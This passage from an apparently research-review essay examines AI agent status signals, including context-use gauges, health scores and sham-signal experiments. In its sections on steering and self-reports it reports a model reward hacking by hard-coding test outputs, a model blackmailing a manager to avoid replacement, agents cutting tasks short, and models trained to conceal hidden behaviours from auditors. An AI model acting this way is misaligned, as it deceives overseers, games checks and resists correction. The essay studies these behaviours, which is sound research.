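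Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, applies the idea to AI by distinguishing interoceptive variables, which directly influence what a system does, from passive telemetry, which doesn't. A battery level could be either. The designer of a learning robot might subtract a cost from its reward whenever its internal variables v, such as battery charge or motor temperature, leave their preferred range:

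reward = task reward − λ × cost(v)

Here λ sets how much the robot's condition counts relative to the task. A robot trained this way could learn to return to its charger before the battery runs out. A battery level that only appeared on a dashboard would be telemetry.

Candia-Rivera proposes four measurable requirements for interoceptive AI. The system must estimate its own operating condition, keep that condition within bounds, adjust its behaviour to its uncertainty, and change its goals when its condition deviates. A status line that displays a token count meets at most the first. Some harnesses act on the count, for example by summarising old messages when the input gets too long. The word "overwhelmed" next to the count may still have no effect on what the system does, though this wouldn't make the count less accurate.

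### From a token count to "overwhelmed"

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes a model's context window, the hard limit on the number of tokens in its input, from its effective context window, the length beyond which its reasoning becomes unacceptably poor. The effective context window is often much shorter.

The A2A-Psychology extension turns context use into a psychological label. It is a proposed addition to Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, and its website states that its content is AI-generated. It is an example of a design, not evidence that the design works. Suppose an agent's context holds 164,000 tokens and its window is 200,000:

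context use = 164,000 / 200,000 = 82%

The software then uses the percentage to label the agent "understimulated" below 15%, "optimal" from 15%, "pressured" from 60% and "overwhelmed" from 80%. Under the design, an agent at 82% should decline new work or refer it to a person.

This label could mislead an operator if the token count is wrong, or if the count is right but predicts the agent's mistakes poorly. Even if the count predicts mistakes well, the word "overwhelmed" could add nothing to the number or suggest a false cause.

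The token count is the easiest part to check, because the operator can compare it with the model provider's usage records. It may be wrong if the software estimates tokens from the number of characters or uses another model's rules for splitting text. The choice of window matters more. *MatClaw* (2026) describes an agent for materials research whose developers cap its context at 200,000 tokens for models that advertise 1 million, based on published studies and their own tests. Measured against the advertised window, 164,000 tokens is only 16%, which changes the agent's status from "overwhelmed" to "optimal".

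### Fixed thresholds and measured performance

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 don't fit two assumptions behind the cut-offs at 60% and 80%. The first is that models work well up to about 60% of their context window and get worse after that. The second is that the same thresholds work for different agents.

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 reading-comprehension questions on texts of different lengths. The model's score for matching the correct answers was about 0.56 when the text filled 40% of the context window and 0.30 at 50%, then stayed at about that level up to 95%. They didn't cut or pad the texts, so the long and short ones differ in content, and the long ones may have been harder. They also searched for a threshold only between 30% and 60%.

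Adding filler to the same problem avoids the first difficulty. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the filler was only spaces, and when the researchers prevented the model from attending to it. Longer context can therefore reduce performance even when the model can retrieve all the information it needs.

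In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to tasks that required agents to use several tools. On harmless tasks, Grok 4 Fast got much worse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and scored zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% by 200,000 tokens.

| Model | Context window | Where performance fell | Share of window | Label at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
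| Qwen2.5-7B | 128,000 | between 51,000 and 64,000 | 40–50% | optimal |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | by 30,000 | 23% | optimal |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | by 200,000 | 20% | optimal |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | between 50,000 and 100,000 | 2.5–5% | understimulated |

In all four cases, performance had already fallen before the signal would have reached "pressured". The label can also indicate strain while performance is still high. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 scored 90.5% with 128,000 tokens of context, only 5 points less than with 32,000. Hadeliya and colleagues list 128,000 tokens as the model's entire context window, so the signal would have read "overwhelmed". Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points over the same range.

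The "understimulated" zone has even less support. It comes from the Yerkes–Dodson curve, a 1908 psychological model in which performance is best at medium arousal. But the AI models in these experiments mostly did best with the shortest contexts.

Context length still matters. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the database vendor Chroma, found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew. But the length at which this becomes serious depends on the model, the task and the text, so an operator has to measure it for each agent. None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026. Random tokens are also a poor imitation of the history a working agent accumulates.

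### Why a long run can fail without fatigue

Suppose an agent has a constant 95% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes 16 steps without a mistake 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶) and 50 steps only 8% of the time. Its token count rises with every step, so a signal based on that count would predict failure. An operator might call this "fatigue", but even if the count is accurate, the agent is no more likely to make a mistake at step 50 than at step 1.

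Labeling a full context as tiredness also wrongly suggests that shortening it should help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this on nine models, many of them small and all fairly old, with artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. With a shortened history and the same number of steps, it multiplied them by about 0.50, so success fell faster.

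Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The experiment shows that trimming the context doesn't reliably fix the decline. It doesn't quite show that the number of steps is the cause, because shortening the history also removed some of the agent's earlier work, and Du and colleagues found that length can do harm by itself.

The accuracy of individual steps also fell during Mittal's longer runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. One wrong balance makes the following balances wrong too, so this drop is not necessarily a sign of fatigue. In a separate task, agents followed a chain of links, looking up each in turn. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every run with four steps but in only 27% of runs with sixteen. Sixteen lookups would probably fill only a small part of its context window, so a context gauge would have given little warning.

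Hard tasks can also make runs longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that each agent's failed runs were 14.0% to 111.9% longer than its successful ones. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful agents took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. A high step count may mean that the task is hard or that the agent is thorough, and an operator can't tell which from the count alone.

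### Testing a combined score

Designers often combine several measurements into a composite signal. A2A-Psychology's "cognitive reserve", for example, weights three inputs that each range from 0 to 1:

reserve = 1 − (0.5 × context use + 0.3 × workload + 0.2 × working-memory load)

When the reserve is below 0.3, the agent should decline new work, ask for a fresh context or refer the matter to a person. An agent with 82% context use and no other load has a reserve of 0.59, so it counts as "overwhelmed" on one signal but has spare capacity on the other. Context use also feeds into the other two inputs, which gives it more influence than its weight of 0.5 suggests. The example response published with the design lists a reserve of 0.41 for 47% context use and a workload of 0.38, but the formula can't give less than 0.45 for those values.

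A designer can find these problems by arithmetic, but needs data to tell whether a score predicts failure. The data should come from tasks that were not used to choose the weights. Even then, a score can do well just because it reflects how hard each task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of a task that task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because all ten runs of a task get the same score.

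The overall figure is a weighted average of two others:

overall AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

Here w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the same model attempted the same task. In the researchers' four main datasets, w was below 0.0007, so the overall AUROC contained almost no information about whether a predictor could tell a failed run from a successful one when the model and task were the same.

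Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested predictors that used measurements such as the number of turns, the length of messages and the number of error words. These resemble the inputs to a status signal, although the study didn't test context share itself. In one large dataset, the AUROC within tasks was 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty, among the runs that lasted that long. In another dataset it stayed at about 0.50. In their simulations, stopping runs early was only worthwhile once the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. An operator can still use a signal that identifies hard tasks to decide which model to assign, but it is a poor reason to interrupt a run.

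A composite score should also predict failure better than any single input does. If the number of failed tool calls predicts failure as well as the full score, the rest of the formula adds only complexity. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that can combine up to 60 measurements per step, including latency, retries and context use. Removing the measures of token uncertainty didn't change the AUROC on any of four datasets. On one set of short runs, a simpler method that measures how far each step lies from those in healthy runs had an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.777 for the more elaborate method.

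Such signals also do not carry over reliably between models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs by a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks, the AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama model's healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885.

A direct check sometimes works better than a score. Dubey wrote software that recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received. The check caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. The monitor's likelihood ratio is about 3. The check's ratio is at least 13, using the upper bound of 4.6% on its false-alarm rate. The check only works when there is a figure to recalculate. Dubey had also deliberately caused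 many of the failures in the datasets.

### A proposed standard for agent health

*Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026) proposes a simpler signal that uses no psychological terms. Every agent would publish its status at a fixed web address, where other agents could check it before sending work. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and the first version, from June 2026, expires on 7 December 2026.

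The status depends mainly on the share of recent requests that received a valid response. An agent is "healthy" at 95% or more, "degraded" from 50% up to 95% or when its slowest responses take more than three times as long as declared, and "unhealthy" below 50%. With fewer than ten requests, its status is "unknown". Such a check can identify agents that fail to return valid responses. Liang reports that only 1.2% of 181,666 agents with public addresses returned one, although many of the addresses may have been out of date.

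The draft calls this share "response calibration", but it doesn't measure whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. "Valid" means only that the response wasn't an error. An agent that answered every request promptly with false information would count as healthy. Liang also warns that a compromised agent could publish a "healthy" status, and that other agents must not treat that status as proof that the agent is trustworthy.

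Even an honest status can be out of date. The draft recommends measuring over 24 hours. Suppose an agent receives requests at a steady rate, answers all of them for a day, and then breaks so that every request immediately returns an error. After t hours, the share of valid responses is

1 − t / 24

The agent remains "healthy" for 72 minutes and doesn't become "unhealthy" for 12 hours. A shorter window would reveal the fault sooner but would contain fewer requests, so a few chance errors could change the status. The draft includes the calculation time and the window length, so a reader can judge how old the information is. A2A-Psychology updates its figures every ten tool calls, but a single call that reads a large file could fill much of the context between updates.

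### Accurate readings and misleading reports

A status signal can be accurate and current but still omit information an operator needs. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, ran an agent that diagnosed faults from records of Linux system activity. In 720 runs, the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, but some of the tools' output never reached the model. The agent's accuracy closely tracked this loss. A context gauge would have shown plenty of free space, so an operator would have needed to compare the tools' output with what the model received to notice the problem.

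A computed signal becomes a self-report when a model passes it on. For example, the software may insert "context use: 47%" into the prompt, and the model may then tell its supervisor that it is running out of space. A correct value in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct report. The customer-service agents were given the correct task stage and still failed to report it. The value may also change what the agent does next, whether or not the agent repeats it correctly. A designer can prevent the reporting error by sending the computed value straight to the supervisor, or catch it by having the harness compare any figure in the model's message with the log.

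Researchers who study interoception distinguish people's accuracy from their self-rated ability, a distinction that also helps in testing such restatements. In a common test, participants count their heartbeats without taking their pulse while a monitor records the true number. Accuracy is how close their count comes to that number, and self-rated ability is how good they believe they are at sensing their body. The researchers also measure how well the two match, because a confident person may count badly.

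When an agent restates its context use, its accuracy is how closely its figure agrees with the log. A claim such as "I keep a close watch on my context" is only a self-rating. To see whether self-ratings match accuracy, a tester would collect many restated figures, along with the agent's stated confidence in each, and check whether the figures given with more confidence contain fewer errors.

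## How can an advisory signal change behaviour it does not control?

An advisory signal is one that the agent, another agent or a person may read, but that no program rule acts on. The same number can be advisory in one system and not in another. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling a context window that is filling up. In one, the harness summarised the older messages once the context was 80% full, whatever the model did. In the other, the harness showed the model a live usage figure, warned it near the limit, and let it decide whether to summarise anything.

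The second arrangement raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on a document-research benchmark from 21% to 56% when its context was limited to 32,000 tokens. It also gave the model a tool for summarising, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the usage figure. The figure could affect the result only because the model read it.

An advisory figure resembles what Candia-Rivera calls passive telemetry, because no rule makes the agent's actions depend on it. But once a harness puts the figure into a language model's prompt, the model computes every later token partly from it, so the figure may no longer be passive in practice.

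Researchers often validate a signal by checking whether it predicts poor performance, but a signal that changes performance can create that link itself. The signal can affect performance when the agent rereads it, when someone else reads it and changes the work, or when it is saved for a later session. Producing the signal can also affect performance because it takes up output and context.

### Acting on a context window that seems nearly full

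Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), a blog post by the maker of the coding agent Devin, describes a behaviour it calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it apparently judged that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop the behaviour, so Cognition added another at the end.

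Cognition enabled a version of the model with a 1-million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. According to the company, the model then behaved normally.

This is an anecdote, as Cognition published no counts or comparison runs, and the setting for the larger window may have changed more than the model's apparent limit. Still, the trick is interesting because it made the limit look larger than the context the agent could actually use, which is much what an experimenter would do to separate the two.

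Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for the same behaviour in six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. A panel of language models searched the reasoning for statements that the task was too long for the available tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up for this stated reason in 73.4% of its failed attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 66.3%, but Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had complained about, did so in only 10.7%. After controlling for the model and the number of disks, attempts with such statements had 15% lower accuracy, and those that succeeded used 54% more tokens.

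Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution will take. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models overestimated by about 24% in attempts with statements about running out, and underestimated by 19% in the others. But because the question came after the attempt, a model could have based its answer on those statements. A model that had given up might also have estimated the tokens needed for a full solution, which would exceed the number it had used even if the estimate was accurate.

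Giving up may sometimes be reasonable, too. The hardest puzzles took 4,095 moves. At an assumed 10 tokens per move, writing them out would take about 41,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning. The researchers put the models' limits at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Their training experiment is better evidence of a causal effect. Training a model only on correct solutions that lacked such statements improved its accuracy more than training it on all correct solutions. But the selected solutions may also have differed in other ways, such as using a more efficient method.

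Devoto and colleagues studied newer models and knew what each one had been shown. They tracked what each model did after its first warning, under a limit of 64,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised older messages and carried on.

Opus's response resembles what Cognition saw in an earlier Claude model. But finishing early may have been sensible here, because the limit was real and Opus used the summarising tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. The experiment also had no runs without the warning at the same point, so nobody knows how often Opus would have finished there anyway.

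Telling the models to consider summarising only once the context was 85% full strongly affected how they used the usage figure. Without that instruction, Kimi's first summary typically came at 29% of a 128,000-token limit instead of about 84%, and DeepSeek's at 40% of a 256,000-token limit instead of 83%. Opus went from almost never summarising to doing so regularly, typically first at 16% of the 128,000-token limit. At limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek without the instruction scored about 8 points lower than when the harness summarised automatically. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change in accuracy.

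The figure's effect therefore depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt, so a designer can't assume that a signal tested with one set of instructions will be harmless with another. The same number of tokens is a higher percentage of a smaller limit, so comparing an agent's behaviour at the same length under two limits would help to separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of length. Devoto and colleagues don't report this comparison.

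Displayed figures can also help. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models become less aware of their own context length as it grows, and that simple hints from the environment substantially improve their estimates. If models rely more on a displayed figure when their own estimates are poor, a wrong figure would do the most damage in long runs.

### Carrying an earlier error forward

A status line that a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's own record affects its later work. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and made a chosen share of them wrong.

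Sinha and colleagues then scored each turn's addition against the previous total, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but also did worse after a faulty one.

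Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models that answered directly, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

Nobody told the models that the totals were wrong, so the experiment shows that a model's record can change the quality of its later work without any comment on that quality. But wrong totals are not status signals, so the idea that a line such as "struggling" has the same effect is a guess. Agents that reason before each action may also be less susceptible.

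Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, altered something closer to a status signal. Qwen3-8B, answering without written reasoning, processed a ledger one record at a time and began each answer with the number of records processed so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Around step 100, Serval then replaced the count in one of the model's own lines with a number 10 too high. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the model's count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs.

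In a second set of runs, Serval made the same change but put a short line with the true count before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model followed whichever number it was given most recently and explicitly, although it could in principle have recounted the records, which were all still in its context.

The task encouraged this because it asked the model to keep a running count, and the natural way to do that is to add 1 to the previous number. The result also comes from a single small model on an artificial task. But many progress reports work the same way. If an agent has reviewed 30 of 50 files but reads in its notes that it has reviewed 40, and continues counting from there, it will stop ten files early.

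One correction may not be enough. In a harder version, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, which caused counting errors, and gave the true count only once, just after the first error. Of the 15 runs that had an error, 5 never returned to the correct count, 1 returned to it only briefly, 4 recovered but later went wrong again, 4 recovered and stayed correct, and 1 had too few steps left to judge. When the true count came before every message, none of the 20 runs had an error.

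### When someone else reads the signal

Other readers of the signal can change an agent's results by changing its work in response. If a program automatically ends a session when it finds a "completed" tag, the signal is no longer advisory. But a supervising model that reads the same tag and moves on produces much the same result, even though no fixed rule requires it to.

If confident success claims swayed a supervising agent, as they did Advani's language-model judges, the supervisor would close unfinished jobs and give extra help to the agents that reported honestly. Over time, the agents that claimed success would appear to need less help.

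A reader's response to a signal can reverse its apparent meaning. In an invented example, agents complete 80% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, whatever their load. To help the busy agents, a human supervisor gives easy jobs to those showing "load: high" and hard jobs to those showing "load: low". In the records, agents with high load complete 80% of their jobs and those with low load complete 50%, so high load appears to improve performance.

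An analyst could detect this by recording which job each agent received and comparing results within the same kind of job. That only works if the records include everything the supervisor changed. A supervisor might also allow more time, check the work more closely or switch to a better model, and the agent's own log often doesn't record these decisions. Advani's experiments used language models as judges, so they can't show how strongly people respond to such a tag.

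### Signals that outlast the state

A status signal saved to a file can influence an agent after the condition it describes has ended. Suppose an agent writes in a file on Monday that it was overloaded and should keep its changes small. On Tuesday, the load is low, but a new session reads the note. The agent still makes only small changes, and its results look like those of an overloaded agent.

Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries and notes to files without being asked, more often near the end of its context window. When the company relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the model didn't detect the omissions. This is again the company's own observation, and the notes were more about the task than about the agent's condition.

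In Devoto and colleagues' system, a summary replaced the original messages in the context, but the model could retrieve the originals from an archive. GPT-6.1 Sol did so after about 19% of its summarising calls, Kimi K3 after 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3%. These are lower bounds, and a good summary often makes checking unnecessary. But if a summary included a false statement such as "all tests pass", the model would probably continue from it in most cases without rereading the original test results.

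Neither Cognition nor Devoto and colleagues followed a status signal from one session into the next. An experimenter could do this by giving new sessions identical project files and varying only the saved status line. Recording the time and the original measurement with each status would at least let a later reader see that the status is old.

### What it costs to produce and read a status line

A status line uses tokens even if its content is irrelevant. In some cases, Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 use more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Those summaries also took up context, which could trigger more summaries.

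Serval measured how extra text affected a count that the model otherwise kept without error. Each block of text appeared just before the current message and was then removed from the history. One block listed the record codes the model had already seen, to help it recognise duplicates, and added roughly 390 tokens at step 100. Duplicate-recognition errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate, but the count failed in all 20 runs. A longer block of irrelevant text also caused the count to fail in all 20. Neither block clearly affected the simple additions the model did at each step.

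The count failed even when the codes were useful. Over 200 steps, Serval's count failed in 19 of 20 runs, both with the real codes and with codes in the same format that never occurred in the ledger. The planned comparison was inconclusive, so this doesn't prove that the two blocks of codes were equally harmful. It does show that an operator should check whether a helpful addition damages parts of the task it was not meant to affect.

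Serval also separated the effect of a short line's content from the effect of its length. The results below cover 200 steps with irrelevant text before each message.

| Added after the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| A neutral line as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| The true count, every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

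The reminder added only about 16 tokens, so a short, accurate status line can be well worth adding. The neutral line contained no information about the count and did not help. Its slightly worse result could be due to chance. The reminder's wording also specified which number to treat as valid, which may have contributed to its effect. The experimenter supplied the reminder, so it was always correct, whereas a deployed agent would need a reliable source for the number.

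Requiring an agent to produce the signal may also change the state it describes, just as asking the model about its mood changed the probe readings before it answered. An experiment on the effect of a signal's content therefore needs a control condition in which the agent produces or reads a neutral line of the same length and format.

### A state that leaves no trace in the text

The changes so far have come from text that the agent or someone else reads, but an internal state can also influence behaviour without appearing in the text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories,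 subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text.

The researchers then steered the model with these vectors on seven programming tasks whose tests it could not pass legitimately. The model could either admit this or cheat (known as reward hacking), for example by writing the expected results into the code. As the researchers increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, measured as a fraction of the usual size of the activations, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

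One task required the model to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate to 100% at +0.05 and lowered it to 0% at −0.05. In one steered run, the model found that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced. It wrote code that checked ten numbers and then used a formula, which would give a wrong total for many other lists. Its reasoning was orderly and showed no sign of desperation. Reducing "calm" also produced cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

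A monitor that read only the text could have noticed the second case but missed the first. The experiment therefore shows that calm wording is poor evidence that such a state is absent. It doesn't show that a direct question would also have failed, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not ask the model for a status report during these tasks.

The results also depended on more than whether an emotion was pleasant. In another test, an earlier version of the model acted as an email assistant that could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs without steering and in 72% with the "desperate" vector added at +0.05. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. A status signal that rated every state only from bad to good would not capture these differences.

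The vectors mostly reflect what is relevant to the next stretch of text rather than a lasting mood, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. Steering also imposes a state artificially, so the effect may differ in size when the state arises on its own.

One transcript suggests how a usage signal might be connected to a model's internal state. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active at the point in the model's reasoning about having used 501,000 tokens and needing to be efficient. If a usage figure activates this vector, and the vector makes shortcuts more likely, that could explain part of what Cognition saw. But the researchers selected this transcript from those with the highest activations, and they did not test the whole sequence from usage figure to shortcuts. Testing it would require changing only the displayed figure, measuring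 the vector's activity and how often the model takes shortcuts, and then repeating the test while holding the vector at its usual level.

### Separating the signal from the true load

An experimenter can use sham signals, which are set without regard to the true state, to find out how much of a signal's apparent validity comes from its own influence. Suppose an agent's load is low or high depending on whether it has few or many other requests to handle. A random number decides whether its status line reads "load: low" or "load: high", regardless of the actual load. The task, the tools and the rest of the prompt stay the same. A program without access to the status line checks whether the agent completed the task.

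| Tasks completed | "Load: low" shown | "Load: high" shown |
|---|---|---|
| True load low | 80% | 60% |
| True load high | 70% | 50% |

With truthful signals, only two of these four combinations occur. Agents complete 80% of tasks when the signal reads "low" and 50% when it reads "high". An operator who saw this 30-point gap would probably conclude that high load seriously harms the agent and that the signal is a good warning.

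The other two combinations separate the effects. Changing only the displayed word from "low" to "high" lowers completion by 20 points, whether the true load is low (80% to 60%) or high (70% to 50%). Changing only the true load lowers it by 10 points. Therefore

30-point gap = 20 points from the signal + 10 points from the load

Two thirds of the apparent validity comes from how the agent responds to the word. Perhaps it skips checks when it reads that its load is high.

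A completely uninformative signal would also seem to work. If a coin toss chose the word, and high and low load were equally common, agents shown "low" would complete 75% of tasks and those shown "high" 55%. The likelihood ratio of "high" for high load would be 1, since the word would appear equally often under both loads. For failure, it would be

P("high" | failed) / P("high" | completed) = (45 / 70) / (55 / 130) ≈ 1.5

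The numbers come from 200 runs, 100 with each word. To compare them with the true load when the agent doesn't see it, the experimenter can show "low" in every run and record the real value separately.

| What is used to predict failure | Completed when it is low | Completed when it is high | Likelihood ratio of "high" for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True load, shown to the agent | 80% | 50% | 1.9 |
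| Coin toss, shown to the agent | 75% | 55% | 1.5 |
| True load, recorded but not shown | 80% | 70% | 1.3 |

In this example, a coin toss that the agent can see predicts failure better than the true load, which it can't see. A signal can therefore create the correlation used to validate it. Sham signals reveal this effect because the displayed word can't depend on the load, so any difference in failure rate between the words must come from displaying them.

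The truthful signal would still be accurate about load, which the operator can verify from the request log. The experiment corrects the belief that load causes most of the failures. Reducing the load without changing the word in the status line would recover at most 10 points, but hiding the status line might recover more without reducing the load. The operator would need some runs without a status line to find out, because the word "low" might itself raise the agent's performance.

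An agent's response to an accurate signal can also make the signal look useless. Suppose high load lowers completion by 10 points, but agents shown "high" check their work, which raises completion by 10 points. If the signal is always accurate, completion is the same under both loads. An operator might remove the signal because it doesn't predict failure, and completion under high load would then fall by 10 points.

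A real experiment would need many runs. With 100 runs in each of the four combinations and the rates above, the 95% interval would be about 11 to 29 points for the signal's effect and about 1 to 19 for the load's effect. Whether the signal matters more under high load would be even harder to tell, because the interval for that difference would extend about 18 points in each direction. The experimenter should also record whether the agent can see other evidence of its load, such as slow tool calls, since a signal that contradicts this evidence may have less effect. Deliberately false signals should be used only in a test environment, where mistakes can't harm customers.

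The existing studies each cover part of this design. Serval changed the displayed count while the true count stayed the same, and Sofroniew and colleagues changed an internal state without displaying anything. Neither study varied the display and the underlying state independently.

Activation readings would need the same test. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers of research by Sofroniew and colleagues, suggests using the emotion vectors as early warnings of misbehaviour. An operator can first record these warnings without showing them to the agent or to anyone who assigns its work, and check how well they predict misbehaviour. If the operator later adds the warnings to the agent's prompt, their accuracy may change because the agent can respond to them.

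## Can training make self-reports more accurate?

Developers can try to train models to report their own states more accurately, but training already shapes what models say about themselves, whatever state they are in. If a developer rewards a model for saying that it has no goals of its own, the model will probably say so whether or not it has any. Its denial is then almost no evidence about whether it has goals, and the same would be true if it had been trained to say that it does.

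Researchers have produced such denials on purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and then trained them to resist attempts to make them admit it. The second stage made them confess less often, even on prompts that were not in their training.

Models can also confess too readily. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer example. A control model with no implanted behaviour produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details came largely from the question.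 Training that makes a model more willing to confess should therefore be tested on cases where there is nothing to confess.

### Learning from questions with known answers

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposed a way to train models to report on states that might matter morally, such as pain and desire, but that nobody can check. A developer would train the model on many questions about itself that have known answers, in the hope that the skill extends to questions about these states.

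The model might be trained on questions about how accurately it answers questions on some topic, whether it wrote a given passage, or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. It can answer some training questions without introspection. For example, it can memorise whether it accepts images. Perez and Long accept such questions as long as others reward the model for using information about its own states. The experiments by Binder and Plunkett also used questions whose answers can be checked.

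To test whether a model's skill at self-report extends to new kinds of questions, the developer leaves whole categories of questions out of training. For example, a model trained on questions about its accuracy might be tested on questions about its internal features. If it succeeds, it has applied a concept to itself without practice on that concept, and Perez and Long hope that it could do the same with "desire". The developer can check the earlier steps, but not whether the model has applied "desire" to itself correctly.

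A model might still answer the final questions from what it has read about AI. Perez and Long therefore suggest training a control model on similar questions that are not about itself, such as the average accuracy on a maths exam instead of "your" accuracy. The developer then compares how often each model claims to have the state:

ratio = P(claims the state | trained on self-questions) / P(claims the state | control)

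Suppose a model trained on self-questions claims to have desires in 60% of answers and the control model does so in 20%. The ratio of 3 shows that the training changed the answers. The model might have learned to detect something, or it might have become more inclined to describe itself as a person. The likelihood ratio of a report is a different quantity, because it compares the same model with and without the state.

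Perez and Long also suggest removing text about consciousness and feelings from the training data so that the model cannot copy it. But a model that has never read about pain may be unable to discuss it. They also acknowledge that training might change the states it is meant to reveal.

### Training models to detect steering

Injected concepts are convenient for this kind of training because the experimenter knows when one is present. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards, and it named the right concept in 71.2%.

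None of the models gave a false alarm in the main test's 125 trials without an injection, so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 2.4% and the likelihood ratio for Qwen's reports is at least 40. But when the researchers varied where in the prompt they injected the vector, Gemma 2 9B had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%, giving likelihood ratios of about 15 to 23. When they trained it with injections only a quarter of the way through the network, it claimed an injection in every trial without one.

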